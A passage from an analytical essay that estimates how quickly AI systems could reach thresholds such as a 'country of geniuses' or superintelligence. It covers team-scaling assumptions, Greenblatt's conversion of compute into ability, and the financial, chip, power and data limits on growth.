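If output is measured as accuracy, averaging independent guesses gives λ = 0.5, and λ falls towards 0 when the guessers share the same errors. In Taylor and Faust's twenty-questions experiment, the results for groups of two and groups of four imply a λ of about 0.

Research is the most relevant case and the hardest to interpret. The commenter on Bostrom's book estimated that the number of scientists has risen a thousandfold since 1800 while the number of major advances has stayed level. Taken at face value, this estimate implies λ = 0. If problems became 30 times harder over the same period, it implies λ = 0.49, and if they became 300 times harder, λ = 0.83. Nobody knows how much harder they became, so the historical record isn't enough to determine λ.

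Genewein and colleagues point to several studies since 2024 of what they call "Multi-Agent Scaling Laws" for AI teams. These studies examine how adding agents saves time but uses more tokens, and they find that the tradeoff depends on how well a task splits up and how the agents organise themselves. λ therefore has no single value. Genewein and colleagues also allow that a collective's abilities might grow faster than its size, at least for a while, which would put λ above 1 during that time.

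λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 are both defensible inputs until someone measures how output changes with team size on long projects. Under DeepMind's definition, choosing one over the other changes the implied number of copies by a factor of ten.

### The best single human

Running more copies of a model does little to help it beat the best person at a task that one person does alone. If one copy can't prove a theorem, a million copies will probably fail too, unless the extra attempts help. Meeting the definitions that compare AI with the best individual therefore depends mainly on better models, which come from more training compute and better algorithms.

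The gap remains at the end of 2026. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. It reports that none met its standard for an employee, although two of the six lead its Capabilities Index. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample, but an ordinary employee is a much lower standard than the best human in the world.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, offers a conversion from compute into ability. For AI that is already near the top of the human range, Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold rise in effective compute could buy all of the following at once:

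- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a rank among human professionals that is 20 times better, so that an AI equal to the 1,000th-best software engineer becomes equal to about the 50th-best

He somewhat prefers to measure the last gain differently, as about 1.2 standard deviations on the bell curve of people in a profession. The two measures roughly agree around the level of the best humans, but the second implies faster progress beyond it.

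Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from comparing successive models on tests where the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on a group of university entrance exams, and he estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o3 beat o1 by about the same margin in programming and mathematics competitions, with ten times the compute. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggests two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four. Language models do best at exam questions, so the conversion may overstate their gains on messier work. Greenblatt calls the exercise speculative.

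In a profession of 2 million people, he puts the best person about five standard deviations above the median. The table shows how many tenfold increases in effective compute an AI would need to reach that level.

| Where the AI starts | Equivalent rank | Tenfold rises, at 1.2 standard deviations each | Tenfold rises, at 20 times better rank each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the median | 50,000th | 2.5 | 3.6 |
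| 3 standard deviations | 2,700th | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 standard deviations | 63rd | 0.8 | 1.4 |

At Google DeepMind's growth rate, each rise takes a year. Greenblatt assumes that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, which would cut this to about ten months. An AI that starts among the top few percent of a profession would then take two to four years to match the profession's best member.

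AI meets the definition "the best human at every task" only when it reaches that level in the profession where it progresses most slowly. An AI may have passed the best human at Go years ago and be close to the best at competition mathematics, but still struggle to run a project for a month. Definitions that require nearly every cognitive task therefore give later dates than the table gives for any field where AI is already strong, while a threshold limited to AI research depends on that one field.

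Greenblatt's conversion also links the number of copies to their quality. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and developers divide the gains as he supposes, each year brings three times the copies at 1.25 times the speed. Labour therefore grows 3.75-fold a year, the same as DeepMind's rate without algorithms, so the 3.75 columns in the first table apply here too. Each copy also improves by 1.2 standard deviations a year. Starting from 7 million human equivalents, a developer would reach the country of 50 million in 1.5 years. An AI that began two standard deviations above the median would need 2.5 years to equal the best person, so the developer would have enough workers about a year before it had geniuses. Starting from 100,000, reaching 50 million would take 4.7 years, so the AI would equal the best person first.

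The growth rate may not be constant. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. In his scenario, a company begins that year with 20,000 AI copies running at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher. He estimates that it would end the year with 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each far better than any person. That is the labour of 4 billion people, and he expects such a population to outcompete the whole world at cognitive work.

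His starting point of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed would outpace 30,000 equally able people by a factor of 33 at λ = 1 and 41 at λ = 0.5, well above the factor of 10 that DeepMind's definition requires. If the copies could do this in every field, they would meet the definition's size and time conditions for ASI on the first day. But they would be best at AI research and worse elsewhere, so they would meet those conditions only in that field and fall short of the requirement to cover virtually all tasks.

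### What could end the growth

Every waiting time in the tables assumes that growth continues, and money is the first limit on the longest ones. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI near $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If that spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as in DeepMind's estimate, it would exceed today's entire world output in about five years. It therefore can't grow at that rate for the 8.5 years in the bottom row of the first table, and even 4.9 years of such growth would bring it close to all current output.

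Even if spending stays flat, cheaper computing and better algorithms multiply the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls by three quarters each year, and calculate that a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This implies fourfold annual growth in the number of copies, which is close to the 3.75 in the tables, so those columns also roughly show what happens if spending stops rising but algorithms keep improving.

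Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a data-centre plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the company leasing them stopped paying. However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing.

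Lenders need revenue to keep rising. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year. You and Bye note that if this revenue tripled every year, it would, "very naively", reach the size of the world economy in about six years, but they don't forecast this. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will have changed the economy enough that the old limits no longer apply.

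The supply of chips also limits how fast the leading companies can grow their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry, whose sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. The fast columns are therefore most credible for waits of less than about three years.

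AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much power as New York State uses, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled each year, so its computing per watt improved by about a third a year. If the world's AI compute tripled every year with the same efficiency gains, its power use would grow 2.25-fold a year and after four years would be about 26 times that of New York State. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so it is hard to see how this could happen in that time.

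A shortage of data would limit the quality of AI systems more than the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and they expect developers to rely more on data that models generate themselves, in simulations and by practising on tasks. If this works badly, the number of copies would keep growing but their quality would stay about where it is today, and the thresholds that compare AI with the best individual would take longer to reach.

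Better models may also need more compute per copy, because they are larger or think for longer. If compute per copy doubled every year, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would increase the number of copies only fivefold a year, and growing from 100,000 copies to 8 billion would take 7.0 years instead of 4.9.

### Which assumption matters most

Some inputs can move a date further than others. For example, growing from 7 million to the 50 million in Amodei's "country of geniuses" takes 0.9 years at tenfold growth per year.

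| Change to one input | New wait for 50 million |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5-fold a year instead of 10 | 2.1 years |
| Start from 400,000, the low end of the interval for OpenAI | 2.1 years |
| Start from 1,200, from the high end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain | 4.6 years |
| AI copies with λ = 0.6 facing people with λ = 0.8 | 3.4 years |

The starting count matters most for the nearer thresholds, because the published estimates span several factors of ten. The growth rate matters more for distant ones. Growing from 7 million to 8 billion takes 7.7 years at 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.1 years at a faster rate.

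The assumption that each copy is an expert matters more than all of these, because extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. A developer whose copies fail Epoch AI's employee standard does not have a country of geniuses, whether it runs 52 million copies or 500 million. By Greenblatt's conversion, moving from the top few percent of a profession to its best member takes two to four tenfold increases in effective compute. In most of the columns above, that takes longer than reaching the headcount of a government or a country.
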